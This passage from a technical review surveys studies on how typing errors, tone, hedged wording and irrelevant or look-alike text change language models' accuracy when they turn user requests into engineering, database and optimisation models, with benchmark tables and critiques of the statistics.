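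Some of the LANTERN scores did not fall. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored slightly higher with mistyped words than with clean text. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, typos had no consistent effect. Kodavali and Singh think the difficulty of those questions outweighs the effect of the typos. A model that is mostly guessing has little accuracy to lose, so a flat score does not by itself show robustness.

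Test results also depend on how the typos are generated. Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that imitates human typing by replacing letters with neighbouring keys, swapping letters typed by different hands and mistyping long words more often. English-speaking judges found an average of 10 of 15 sentences natural, compared with about 5 of 15 with random errors. With 40% of the words mistyped, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 (2025) solved 42.7% of a set of multilingual maths problems when the errors were human-like and 26.0% when they were random. Many of the human-like errors probably appear in models' training data. Tests that insert random characters, such as the "s5wan" of Tsuji and colleagues, may therefore make models seem less robust than they would be with real users.

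In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, in up to 12 languages. A 10% typo rate barely affected Qwen3's ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Typos hurt most in mathematics, where a 70% rate lowered the average Qwen3 score from about 40% to 27%.

Typos reduced the scores of larger Gemma models less than those of smaller ones. At a 10% typo rate, the smallest lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest 3.7%, but the smallest and largest Qwen3 models both lost 5.7%. Further training to follow instructions raised the scores but did not reduce the losses. Adding more worked examples to the prompt did not reduce them either. English was among the least affected languages. At a 10% typo rate, Gemma's average score in English rose slightly, while Qwen3 lost 17.5% of its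 score in Bengali. An English-only test could therefore underestimate the effect of typos on a front end with users around the world.

There are fewer results for commercial models. The newest are for GPT-5.4 (2026), though OpenAI has released newer models since. Zhu and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, BoolQ and two tests of everyday reasoning, with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model works through a problem before answering.

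| Model | Test | Typing errors | Clean score | Score with errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | MMLU | 5% of words, mixed | 66.7% | 51.0% | Suresh and colleagues |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | MMLU | 5% of words, mixed | 82.1% | 74.9% | Suresh and colleagues |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano (2025) | MMLU | 5% of words, mixed | 91.3% | 86.5% | Suresh and colleagues |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Average of four tests | 10% of words, neighbouring keys | 87.8% | 79.8% | Zhu and colleagues |
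| GPT-5.4 without thinking (2026) | Average of four tests | 10% of words, neighbouring keys | 90.8% | 81.5% | Zhu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 with thinking (2026) | Average of four tests | 10% of words, neighbouring keys | 90.5% | 75.8% | Zhu and colleagues |

GPT-5.4 was no more robust than GPT-4o, and it did worse with thinking than without. Swapped letters lowered its score less, by 5.0 points without thinking and 8.7 with. Suresh and colleagues report that most of GPT-5-thinking-nano's written reasoning suggested it had detected the errors, but its score still fell by almost 5 points, so detecting a typo is evidently not enough to undo its effect.

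The GPT-5.4 figures may overstate the effect of misspelling. Zhu and colleagues do not mention excluding digits from the noise they added, and they find that numeric tokens dominate the failures on GSM8K. If a typo changed 15 apples to 16, a model that correctly solved the altered problem would still have been marked wrong. Some of the measured loss would then come from mistyped numbers, which a model could not have corrected however well it understood language.

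Results conflict on whether asking the model to clean up the text first helps. Zhu and colleagues found that neither spell-checking nor self-repair consistently restored accuracy. But Zhuo and colleagues, who inserted an invisible character after every letter, found that instructing Qwen3-30B to remove the noise before solving the problem raised its score on GSM8K from 57.5% to 72.8%.

The rewritten text can be wrong. With thinking switched off and no instruction to clean up the text, the same model answered correctly 93% of the time when it rewrote the problem faithfully, but only 28% of the time when its rewrite contained an error or omission. These flawed rewrites were twice as common as faithful ones. The corruption in this experiment was far heavier than ordinary typing errors, but the result shows that a model can change the meaning of a request while cleaning it up. If the front end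 displays the cleaned-up request, the user at least has a chance to notice the change.

### Names that have to match an existing model

Many requests refer to something that already exists, such as a room in a building model or a section in a steel catalogue. The correct spelling is the one in that model or catalogue, even if it contains a typo. If a room is named "Corridoor" in the building model, a language model that corrects the name to "Corridor" makes the lookup fail. Swapping two digits can also turn one valid name into another. W12x35 and W12x53 are both standard American steel beams, but the second weighs about 50% more.

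Some evidence on misspellings comes from outside engineering. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) describes a natural-language interface to a database about how an image classifier makes its decisions. A user asks, for example, what percentage of bedroom images contain both a bed and a wall, and a language model turns the question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The paper's examples of misspellings are in names that have to match database entries: "bedrrom", "kitchn" and "chiar".

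Vasu and Mangannavar fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B (2024) on 50,000 artificial question-and-query pairs and compared it with a rule-based program that searches for fixed text patterns. They applied seven perturbations to 500 questions, though not every perturbation suited every question. The rule-based program always produced a query that ran.

| Perturbation | Questions | Gemma 2: query ran | Gemma 2: correct result | Rules: correct result |
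|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 150 | 97.3% | 89.3% | 72.0% |
| Padding | 500 | 98.4% | 86.6% | 80.8% |
| Misspellings | 275 | 98.9% | 79.6% | 48.7% |
| Telegram style | 450 | 99.1% | 75.3% | 74.9% |
| Swapped words | 384 | 98.7% | 73.4% | 67.2% |
| Grammar errors | 140 | 98.6% | 67.9% | 84.3% |
| Dropped words | 303 | 96.7% | 42.6% | 39.9% |

The fine-tuned model's advantage over the rule-based program was by far the largest on misspellings, as expected, because a fixed pattern for "kitchen" does not match "kitchn". Even so, for about 19% of the misspelled questions, the model produced a query that ran but returned the wrong result. The rule-based program did so for 51%, which shows that fixed rules do not prevent these silent errors if they always return something.

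Vasu and Mangannavar also publish a "robustness score", which is easy to mistake for accuracy. Gemma 2's score of 89% for misspellings means that it kept 89% of its success rate on clean questions. Its success rate on misspelled questions was 79.6%, which implies a clean rate of about 89%, but its clean rate in the main test was 95.2%. The same calculation gives about 81% for the rules, against 74.4% in the main test. Vasu and Mangannavar don't explain these differences. With the implied rates, the fine-tuned model's lead over the rules on clean questions falls from 21 points to about 8, while its lead on misspelled questions remains 31 points.

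The rule-based program did 16 points better on bad grammar. Vasu and Mangannavar dismiss this as "deafness to syntax", because a program that only looks for key words cannot be confused by their order. That explanation is correct, but the advantage still helps a user who wants the right number.

A further test used question types absent from the training data. For several of these types, all of Gemma 2's queries ran but none returned the correct result, because the model used the closest query pattern it had learned. Vasu and Mangannavar call this "graceful degradation". In an engineering tool, the user would get a plausible answer to a different question from the one they asked.

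## Changes of tone and wording

A request can be free of typing errors and still sound nothing like the sentences that a front end's developers had in mind. Researchers use the word "tone" for several different things. In the EPlus-LLM noise test it meant paraphrase, while most general tests of language models use it for politeness and rudeness. An engineering request can vary in at least five ways:

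| Variation | Example | Possible effect on the output | Correct engineering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "a box measuring 30 by 40 m, 3.5 m tall" | A value lands in the wrong slot | The same |
| Formality | "gimme a box, three and a half metres high" | The front end misreads a colloquial number | The same |
| Politeness or rudeness | "Would you kindly...", "Don't mess this up" | The answer becomes longer or shorter | The same |
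| Urgency | "I need this by noon" | The language model skips steps | Usually the same |
| Hedging | "about 30 m", "under 200 MPa if you can" | A flexible value becomes fixed, or a fixed one flexible | Possibly different |

Tone can affect the output because a language model computes each new token from all the tokens before it, so a greeting or an insult is part of the input along with the dimensions. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) attributes the effect to training on human feedback. In human conversation, the tone of a question predicts the style of a suitable reply, and models learn this link. A model might therefore give an impatient user a shorter answer, which in an engineering tool could mean fewer checks or a missing output. This explanation is plausible, but the paper's experiments do not test it.

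Urgent wording sometimes affects how a simulation should be set up. A request for "just a quick estimate" could justify a coarser mesh, the grid of small pieces into which a simulation divides an object, while "I need this by noon" gives no reason to change the simulation.

### Hedged requirements

Hedging can change what the user is asking for. In a plain simulation the change is small, because the solver needs one length and 30 m is the obvious choice for "about 30 m", provided that the specification marks the value as approximate. The change matters more when the software chooses the dimensions. If wall panels are 4.2 m wide, a wall of seven whole panels is 29.4 m long, which satisfies "about 30 m" but not "30 m".

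A hedged limit is harder to handle. Take the steel cantilever from the previous section again, 2 m long and 100 mm wide, with 1 kN at its free end. The bending stress at the fixed end is

$$\sigma = \frac{6FL}{bh^2}.$$

Suppose the user wants the lightest bar and the supplier sells bars 24 and 30 mm deep, with stresses of 208 and 133 MPa. If the user writes "under 200 MPa", only the 30 mm bar is acceptable. If the user writes "under 200 MPa if you can", a literal reading gives the same answer, because one of the bars meets the limit. But the user may have meant the limit as a preference, and then the 24 mm bar could be the better choice, since it is 20% lighter and only 4% over the limit.

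The two readings are different optimisation problems. With $m(h)$ for the mass of the bar, the firm limit means

$$\min_h\; m(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sigma(h) \le 200\ \text{MPa},$$

and the preference means

$$\min_h\; m(h) + w\,\max\bigl(0,\ \sigma(h) - 200\ \text{MPa}\bigr).$$

The weight $w$ is the extra mass that the user would accept to avoid one megapascal of excess stress. The request doesn't give its value, so the front end has to ask for it or show both bars. The front end can also make the opposite mistake and treat a firm limit as a preference, since a polite user may state a firm limit as "Could you maybe keep it under 200 MPa?"

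Direct tests of hedged engineering requirements are hard to find, but one interface had a similar problem with imprecise answers. *Large Language Model Interface for Home Energy Management Systems* (Michelon, Zhou and Morstyn, 2025) describes a front end for software that schedules a home's heating and car charging. A language model asks the resident for eight values, including the city, the number of electric cars, and the lowest and highest comfortable temperatures, and stores them in the exact format the scheduling software needs.

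A second language model played the resident at three levels of precision. At the easy level it answered in one short sentence with dates in the right format. At the hard level it had to give two sentences and an explanation, and its background information included a diesel pickup and a motorcycle alongside the electric cars. Michelon and colleagues tested three open models with 7 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024, in 20 conversations per level, so each figure below covers 160 values. These are the results for their best set-up, in which the model had a worked example and wrote down its reasoning before each step:

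| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 84.4% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 96.9% | 87.5% | 78.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 91.9% | 86.3% | 69.4% |

Changes in wording don't explain all of the 18-to-24-point losses. The harder levels also changed the date format and added irrelevant vehicles, and the scoring counted "OXFORD" as wrong if the expected value was "Oxford". The models tested were also small, so the figures probably overstate the problem for a current front end.

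Temperatures were among the values with the worst results because the simulated resident sometimes hedged. When the interface asked for the maximum, the resident might answer that it was "between 18 and 19 degrees Celsius". The model could then store the average, 18.5, instead of the expected 19. Michelon and colleagues conclude that it should have asked a second question. The error is silent because 18.5 is also a valid temperature.

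### Politeness and rudeness

The politeness studies use multiple-choice questions, not engineering models. They show whether an irrelevant change of tone can affect a language model's answers, but not how often it would cause errors in a simulation.

The best-known result is that rudeness improves accuracy. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) had ChatGPT write 50 questions in mathematics, science and history. They then varied the tone of each question by adding a prefix, such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" (very polite) or "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" (very rude). The neutral version had no prefix. GPT-4o (2024) answered every version ten times, and its average accuracy rose from 80.8% for the very polite questions to 82.2% for the neutral and 84.8% for the very rude ones.

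A 4-point difference on 50 questions amounts to two questions. Eight of the ten pairwise comparisons between tones were statistically significant, but the test compared ten runs on the same questions. It therefore shows that the difference recurs on those questions, but is only weak evidence that it would appear on others.

The advantage almost disappeared when Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test for a longer paper, also titled *Mind Your Tone*. In February 2026 GPT-4o scored 82.2% on the very polite questions and 82.6% on the very rude ones. Its lowest score was now 80.4%, on the neutral questions. They also tested three other models and added a set of 570 questions from MMLU, ten from each of its 57 subjects, with flattery and threats as two further tones. In the third paper, Kumar and Dobariya reran the 570 questions, but told the models to reason step by step and matched the prefixes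 in length, at 18 to 25 words.

| Model | 50 questions, five tones | 570 questions, seven tones | 570 questions, seven tones, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 80.4–82.6% | 79.3–81.3% | 87.8–89.0% |
| GPT-5-nano (2025) | 99.2–99.6% | 71.2–82.4% | 86.2–87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 97.2–99.2% | 89.4–90.7% | 87.6–90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (2025) | 84–92% | 60.5–73.0% | 85.3–88.2% |

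Each range spans a model's scores from its worst tone to its best. Most ranges are narrow, and the best tone differs between models. In the first MMLU test, threats gave Gemini 2.5 Flash its highest score and both OpenAI models their lowest.

The published effect sizes make some of these differences look bigger than they are. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, Cohen's d between threatening and neutral wording is 1.6, which is very large by the usual convention, but accuracy differs by only 1.3 points, or seven to eight questions out of 570. Cohen's d is large here because it divides the difference by the variation between runs, and this model's score hardly varied from run to run.

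The two wide ranges in the first MMLU test are real effects, at least for those prefixes. Compared with neutral wording, threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points and flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's by 10. With written reasoning and the new prefixes, GPT-5-nano scored slightly higher with threats than with neutral wording, 86.9% against 86.4%. Both the instructions and the prefixes had changed, so the cause isn't certain, but working through a question in writing gives a model more opportunity to disregard an odd opening line.

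Tone had a larger effect on the length of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used an average of 1,222 tokens after the neutral prefix and 2,195 after the polite one. Kumar and Dobariya present this as an effect of tone, but their prefixes also contain different instructions: to leave out "any extra text" (rude), to answer with a single letter (neutral) and to evaluate the question "carefully" (polite). Some of the difference is probably due to the model following these instructions.

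Older models may have been more sensitive to insults. Dobariya and Kumar report that very rude prompts lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B in a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues. GPT-4 scored between 73.9% and 79.1% across eight levels of politeness, with no trend from rude to polite. The best level of politeness also differed between English, Chinese and Japanese, according to a summary of cross-lingual research in *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025).

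The findings agree only loosely. Tone can shift a score, usually by 1 to 3 points, but nobody can predict the direction for a new model, so engineers have no reason to write rude prompts. Most of this evidence comes from three papers by the same two researchers, and none of the four models they tested is a current flagship.

### Rewording with the mathematics held fixed

Dobariya and Kumar suggest in their first paper that tone may matter through perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of $t$ tokens it is

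$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 13 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 13 equally likely tokens.

*OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task much closer to an engineering front end. A language model reads a planning problem in ordinary language, such as finding the shortest delivery route, and writes code for Gurobi, a solver that computes the best solution. An answer counts as correct if it comes within 0.1% of the known optimum. For comparison, the model also tries to solve the problems in text, without a solver.

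To isolate the effect of wording, Chen and colleagues wrote three versions of a problem with identical numbers and constraints. In the easy version of the route problem, with a perplexity of 13.2, a delivery service has to visit four cities by the shortest route. The hard version, with a perplexity of 22.6, presents the same task as a "canonical TSP instance involving 4 nodes" (TSP stands for travelling salesman problem) that requires "a shortest Hamiltonian tour". The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) stayed stable as the perplexity rose.

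Small changes to the problem itself reduced accuracy far more. In the knapsack problem, where a hiker chooses what to pack, Chen and colleagues added that the hiker must take exactly one of the first two items, and that taking the third reduces the capacity by 2 kg. Accuracy fell markedly with this and similar additions, although the problems were no harder mathematically. Some of the failures occurred because the models left out a constraint. Chen and colleagues think the models rely on familiar textbook versions of each problem and lose accuracy when a request departs from them.

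The result is good evidence that technical language doesn't hurt a strong model's performance, but it covers only one direction of rewording. The "hard" version is more precise than the easy one, and even names the textbook problem. The test did not include vague or rambling requests from someone who has never heard of a Hamiltonian tour. It also used only ten problems at each size, so a single failure moves the score by 10 points and the test could not reliably detect a small loss.

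*EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from 2023 to 2025 on a wider range of engineering problems. Questions at the first and easiest of its three levels need one formula, for example to find the energy that a 200 W drone uses in 30 minutes. The second level needs several steps, and the third consists of 43 open-ended modelling problems from student competitions. On "perturbed" versions of the questions, average accuracy fell from 82.9% to 81.5% at the first level and from 66.6% to 61.6% at the second.

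These losses do not isolate the effect of wording. A language model produced the perturbed versions, and its instructions let it change the phrasing, the numbers or both and told it to make the answer "as difficult as possible" while keeping it correct. Many of the originals came from public question sets such as GSM8K and MMLU, which the models may have seen in training. Harder numbers and lost familiarity could therefore explain some or all of the drop. The figures do show a difference between models. On the second level, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.2 points, GPT-4.1 Nano 9.3 and Qwen2.5-7B 11.4.

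The open-ended problems give a cleaner comparison because the rewriting had to keep their numbers and logic. The average score fell from 5.37 to 5.34 out of 10. Scores for individual models changed more. GPT-4.1 Mini fell from 6.79 to 6.38, while GLM-4-9B rose from 4.83 to 5.17.

Zhou and colleagues also rewrote the questions as pure mathematics, and average accuracy on the second level jumped to 79.2%. They take this as a sign that models struggle to turn engineering language into equations. That may be so, but the rewriting also removes much of the engineering from the task. In one example, the original question asks for the length of a platform 2 m wide that sinks 0.01 m under a load of 60 kg. The mathematical version reads "Let x = 60 / (2 * 0.01 * 1000)", which leaves only the arithmetic.

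### What a small average can hide

Average accuracy may change little because wording hardly matters, or because wording changes many answers and the gains and losses cancel. If $b$ answers out of $n$ change from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, accuracy changes by $(c-b)/n$, while the share of answers that flipped between right and wrong is $(b+c)/n$.

Both counts can be recovered for one model in the first MMLU test. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Dobariya and Kumar used McNemar's test, whose p-value depends only on $b$ and $c$. Together with the net change, the p-value fixes both numbers. The following counts are independent arithmetic on their published figures, with 570 questions in each row:

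| Tone, compared with neutral | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Answers that flipped | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very rude | 38 | 16 | 9.5% | −3.9 points |
| Threatening | 60 | 22 | 14.4% | −6.7 points |
| Flattering | 76 | 17 | 16.3% | −10.4 points |

With a very rude prefix, the number of answers that flipped was more than twice the net change. This model gave practically identical answers in repeated runs, so chance variation can't explain the flips.

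Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a low-cost model, was at its most sensitive here. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash varied by only 1.3 points overall, but by 18 to 23 points in its five most sensitive subjects, which included formal logic and high-school physics. With ten questions per subject, that is about two questions each, and selecting the five worst of 57 subjects makes the variation look large. The result only hints that a stronger model's stable overall score can hide changes in individual answers.

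For strong models, the evidence suggests that rewording matters little on average, provided that the new wording keeps every value and constraint. It doesn't show how often rewording a particular request would change the resulting engineering model. Measuring that requires comparing the results for each prompt with those for its reworded version. The OPT-Engine problems would suit this comparison because the same numbers appear in all three wordings, but Chen and colleagues report only the accuracy for each wording, not how many problems changed from solved to unsolved.

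## Redundant and irrelevant text

People often write more than a front end needs. They repeat a dimension, thank the software, explain what the building is for or mention their last job. The harm from this extra text seems to depend less on its length than on how closely it resembles the text the front end needs.

Take a complete request for the steel cantilever from the earlier sections: "Find the tip deflection of a steel cantilever 2 m long, 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep, with 1 kN at the free end." The answer is about 0.19 mm, and none of these additions changes it:

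| Kind of surplus | Added sentence | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition of a stated value | "So that's 2 m from wall to tip." | Little, as long as the two values agree |
| Meaningless filler | "Right, okay, here goes." | Little, because the words fit no slot in the specification |
| True but unneeded context | "It's for the bakery's new storeroom." | The front end might add something nobody requested |
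| Distractor | "The beam it replaces was 150 mm deep." | The front end might use 150 mm |

With a depth of 150 mm, the computed deflection rises to 0.45 mm. An irrelevant sentence can also resemble an instruction. Given "The workshop always tries to save steel", a front end might search for a thinner beam instead of analysing this one.

Distractors are the hardest surplus to discard because they compete with the right value for the same slot. To reject 150 mm, the front end has to work out that the number describes a different beam. The arithmetic of attention suggests why this is difficult. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token $i$ a relevance score $s_i$ and a weight

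$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose, using invented scores, that "200" scores 6 and each of 20 filler tokens scores 1. "200" then gets 88% of the weight. Adding 20 more filler tokens would lower its share to 79%, but instead adding a single "150" that also scores 6 would lower it to 47%. Real models combine many such calculations over many layers, and later layers can correct earlier ones.

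### Repetition and filler

Repeating a prompt can improve the answer. A language model usually processes text in one direction, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If a long table comes before the question, the model processes the table without any information about the question. If the prompt appears twice, the model can use the question from the first copy when it processes the table in the second.

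Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested the effect of giving the whole prompt twice on seven models from early 2025 or before, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models answered without written reasoning, repetition significantly improved the score in 47 of 70 tests and significantly lowered it in none. The threshold for significance was lenient, but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results, split between gains and losses. The largest gains came on a task built to show the effect, finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 21% to 97%.

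The benefit of repetition mostly disappears when the model reasons in writing before it answers. With step-by-step reasoning, Leviathan and colleagues found five gains, one loss and 22 results with no clear difference. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen2.5-32B (2024), which gained an average of 3.1 points from a repeated question when it had to answer directly, but 0.7 points with ordinary prompts. Repetition might help most in a front end that fills in its specification without reasoning first. However, these experiments repeated the entire prompt word for word, while users tend to repeat one value in different words.

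Accuracy did not improve when Leviathan and colleagues instead padded prompts with filler (full stops) to the length of a doubled prompt. The "giraffe building" prompts in the EPlus-LLM noise test also contained mostly filler, which may be why they caused no reported errors.

### Context and look-alikes

Tests that add surplus text to requests to simulation or design software seem to be rare. *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026) has 600 mechanical parts, each with one description of its appearance and another of the steps to construct it. It tests how a model handles these two styles of complete description, but not how it handles surplus text. In *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026), models had to write complete simulation files for a fluid network. Their simulation fidelity was zero in every set-up, so surplus text could not have lowered it further.

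The closest engineering evidence comes from EngiBench's 43 open-ended modelling problems. Zhou and colleagues scored how well each model picked out the relevant facts from complex or redundant descriptions. The models did this "relatively well", and better than they applied engineering knowledge or handled uncertainty. However, EngiBench has no matching versions of these problems without the redundant text, so the scores do not measure how much that text lowered performance.

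Tests on mathematics problems have compared models' answers with and without irrelevant text. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives an example from 2023 in which a model was asked how old Jessica is if she is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The model answered correctly, but failed when the problem also included a sentence about the age of Claire's father 20 years ago. (The sentence implies that he was 14 when Claire was born, so it might distract a human reader too.) *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) cites a later experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which one irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%, the largest drop they reported.

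Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, compared irrelevant text with text that resembles the task. They ran seven models from 2025 on 11 general tests, adding a random document, a random chat history or a "hard negative". The last is a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. These are some of the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Test | No added text | Random document | Random chat | Text resembling the question |
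|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine facts from several passages (MuSiQue) | 87.3% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 37.4% |
| Handling shop customers' requests with software tools (TauBench) | 74.8% | 70.4% | 40.0% | 25.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Average of all 11 tests | 77.8% | 70.8% | 62.5% | 48.0% |

All seven models had their lowest average scores with the look-alike text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell sharply on tasks that involve finding the right fact or calling the right function, which an engineering front end also has to do. In competition mathematics, the look-alike text hurt its scores no more than a random document did.

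The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and is calculated with a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. This model scored 0.8% on one test. With an ordinary average of its 11 published scores, the drop is 45%.

Lee and colleagues also gave the models tools such as a document search and a calculator. The tools raised scores on clean prompts but lowered them on noisy ones. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that carry over from one step to the next, for example when a search based on the distractor returns more irrelevant text. Front ends that look up manual pages before writing code could have the same problem.

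### Constraint problems in disguise

A more detailed test comes from constraint programming, a method for solving problems such as timetabling and packing. The user lists the unknowns, the values each can take and the rules they must satisfy, and a solver searches for a combination that satisfies them all. A language model has to turn a description into a formal model before the solver can run, as it does in a front end for simulation, although no physics is involved.

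Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, used Sudoku and the first ten problems from CSPLib, a public collection of constraint problems. They gave the descriptions to GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 and asked for a model in MiniZinc, a language for writing constraint problems. Each language model had one attempt per description, with no examples and at temperature zero.

Pellegrino and Mauro rewrote every problem twice. The first rewrite moved the problem to a new setting, such as from a car factory to a knapsack maker, but was meant to keep its structure. The second kept the new setting and added a distractor. They graded the output by hand and counted a model as correct if it was clearly an attempt to solve the intended problem, even if some rules were wrong.

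| Language model | Original description | New setting | New setting and distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 (2025) | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| GPT-4 | 9 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 10 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 5 of 11 |

The new setting for Sudoku replaced the digits with queens in nine different garments on a 9 by 9 chessboard. This misled none of the language models, and GPT-4 explicitly recognised the puzzle. With the distractor, an added instruction to "maximise the number of queens garments on the board" while avoiding attacks, all three produced an optimisation model, which looks for the best solution by some measure, whereas Sudoku requires only a valid one.

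The original car sequencing problem schedules cars with different options through workstations of limited capacity. In the knapsack version, even before the distractor was added, all three language models used a single figure for total demand instead of a separate figure for each type of knapsack, a mistake none had made with cars. When the distractor mentioned maximising the number of items each knapsack could hold, all three made that the objective.

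Redundant text may sometimes have helped the models. In a problem about secret shoppers who visit shop workers, the new version replaced the workers with law enforcement officers and removed some redundant numerical details. All three language models then left out the rule that every visit must come from a different person, though Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 had included it before. Pellegrino and Mauro suspect that the redundant calculations had made the rule easier to model, but the change of setting could also explain the result.

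#### Memory and mathematics

Pellegrino and Mauro suspected that the high scores on the original problems came partly from memory, because CSPLib and many solutions to its problems are public. To test this, they gave each language model the first half of a description and asked it to write the rest. They then judged by eye whether the continuation had the same objective, concepts and phrasing as the original. Claude 4 succeeded on five of the 11 descriptions, GPT-4 on four and DeepSeek-R1 on six, one of them possibly by luck.

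The test is only a rough measure of memorisation, because a language model might guess a plausible ending for a problem it has never encountered, or fail to reproduce one that was in its training data. Claude 4 modelled all 11 original problems correctly, including the six it could not complete, so it evidently did not need to recall the wording to succeed.

Distractors seemed to affect the language models less when a problem included explicit mathematics. Three problems kept a precise mathematical statement in every version: filling a table under algebraic rules, arranging notes so that every musical interval occurs, and minimising a formula for repetition in a sequence. With distractors added, the three models got eight of nine attempts right on these problems and two of 24 right on the other eight, both by DeepSeek-R1. These counts are totals from the published case descriptions. Pellegrino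 and Mauro noticed the pattern after the experiment, so it still needs testing on the same problem with and without its formula.

#### When a distractor is a reasonable request

The results are less clear as evidence of distraction because, by a rough count, nine of the 11 distractors express a wish or an instruction. In one scheduling problem about research teams, for example, the distractor is that the coordinator wants each team to be "as interdisciplinary as possible". All three language models included this wish, and Pellegrino and Mauro marked them wrong because it was not in the stated objective. A human consultant might well have included it too, or asked about it.

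Even an unwanted objective does not always change the solution. One packing problem became the design of a park, with the distractor "minimise the unused areas by covering the whole park". If a layout that covers the whole park exists, minimising the unused area leads to one, which is what the original problem requires. The Sudoku distractor is more ambiguous, because maximising the number of queens would fill the board, as in Sudoku, but maximising the number of different garments would need only nine queens.

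Two distractors state only facts, so they are a fairer test of the ability to ignore irrelevant text. One says that because of misalignment in cutting, "some panel arrangements may not be feasible", and the other says that signal beacons differ in range and cost. Claude 4 had modelled both problems correctly in their new settings, but with the distractors it added rules for misalignment and cost. DeepSeek-R1 added neither and pointed out that the description gave no specific constraints for misalignment. In these two cases at least, Claude 4 invented requirements, an error that would give no warning in an engineering tool.

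The study is also small, with 11 problems and one attempt each, so a single problem moves a score by nine percentage points. Claude 4's fall from eight solved problems to two is still unlikely to be chance, because it lost six problems and gained none. If losses and gains were equally likely, six changes in the same direction would happen only about 3% of the time. Pellegrino and Mauro acknowledge that some of their rewrites may be ambiguous. The knapsack text, for instance, refers to "a certain number of different knapsacks", which could easily mean one total. All three language models are also out of date. Pellegrino and Mauro left out GPT-5, which was already available, because it did not let them set the randomness to zero.

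### Finding the right number in a table

Extra information in engineering often comes as data. A table of steel grades may list a yield strength of 355 MPa, at which the steel begins to deform permanently, and a tensile strength of 470 MPa, at which it breaks. Someone checking a beam for permanent deformation needs the yield strength, but the two values have the same unit and similar names.

Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *NLData2Opt*, tested a similar task with newer models. They took 1,126 planning problems from two earlier benchmarks, NLP4LP and Mamo, in which the text contains every number ready to use. A language model had to turn each problem into code for an optimisation solver. Liu and colleagues then made the input more realistic in steps:

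- They moved the numbers from the text into separate tables.
- They replaced some numbers with values from which the model had to derive them. For example, a profit of $3 per sandwich became a cost of $1 and a price of $4.
- They replaced other numbers with a history from which the model had to predict the next value.
- They added irrelevant data to each of these versions.

The correct solution was supposed to stay the same throughout, apart from any error in the predictions. A score of 1 means that the solver returned the right optimal value. Code that fails to run scores 0, and a result that is 10% off scores 0.9, so the scores overstate the share of exact answers. Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) scored as follows on the full benchmark:

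| Form of the input | NLP4LP | Mamo, easy | Mamo, complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers in the text | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Numbers in tables | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Numbers in tables, with irrelevant data | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Some numbers to derive | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Some numbers to derive, with irrelevant data | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Several numbers to predict | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
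| Several numbers to predict, with irrelevant data | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The first row is close to the format of the earlier benchmarks. Scores were 0.19 to 0.44 lower than in that row when the model had to both derive numbers and ignore irrelevant data. Irrelevant data lowered the score in every comparison, by 0.02 to 0.19. Having to derive a value often lowered it more, so the drop from the earlier benchmarks is not due to distraction alone.

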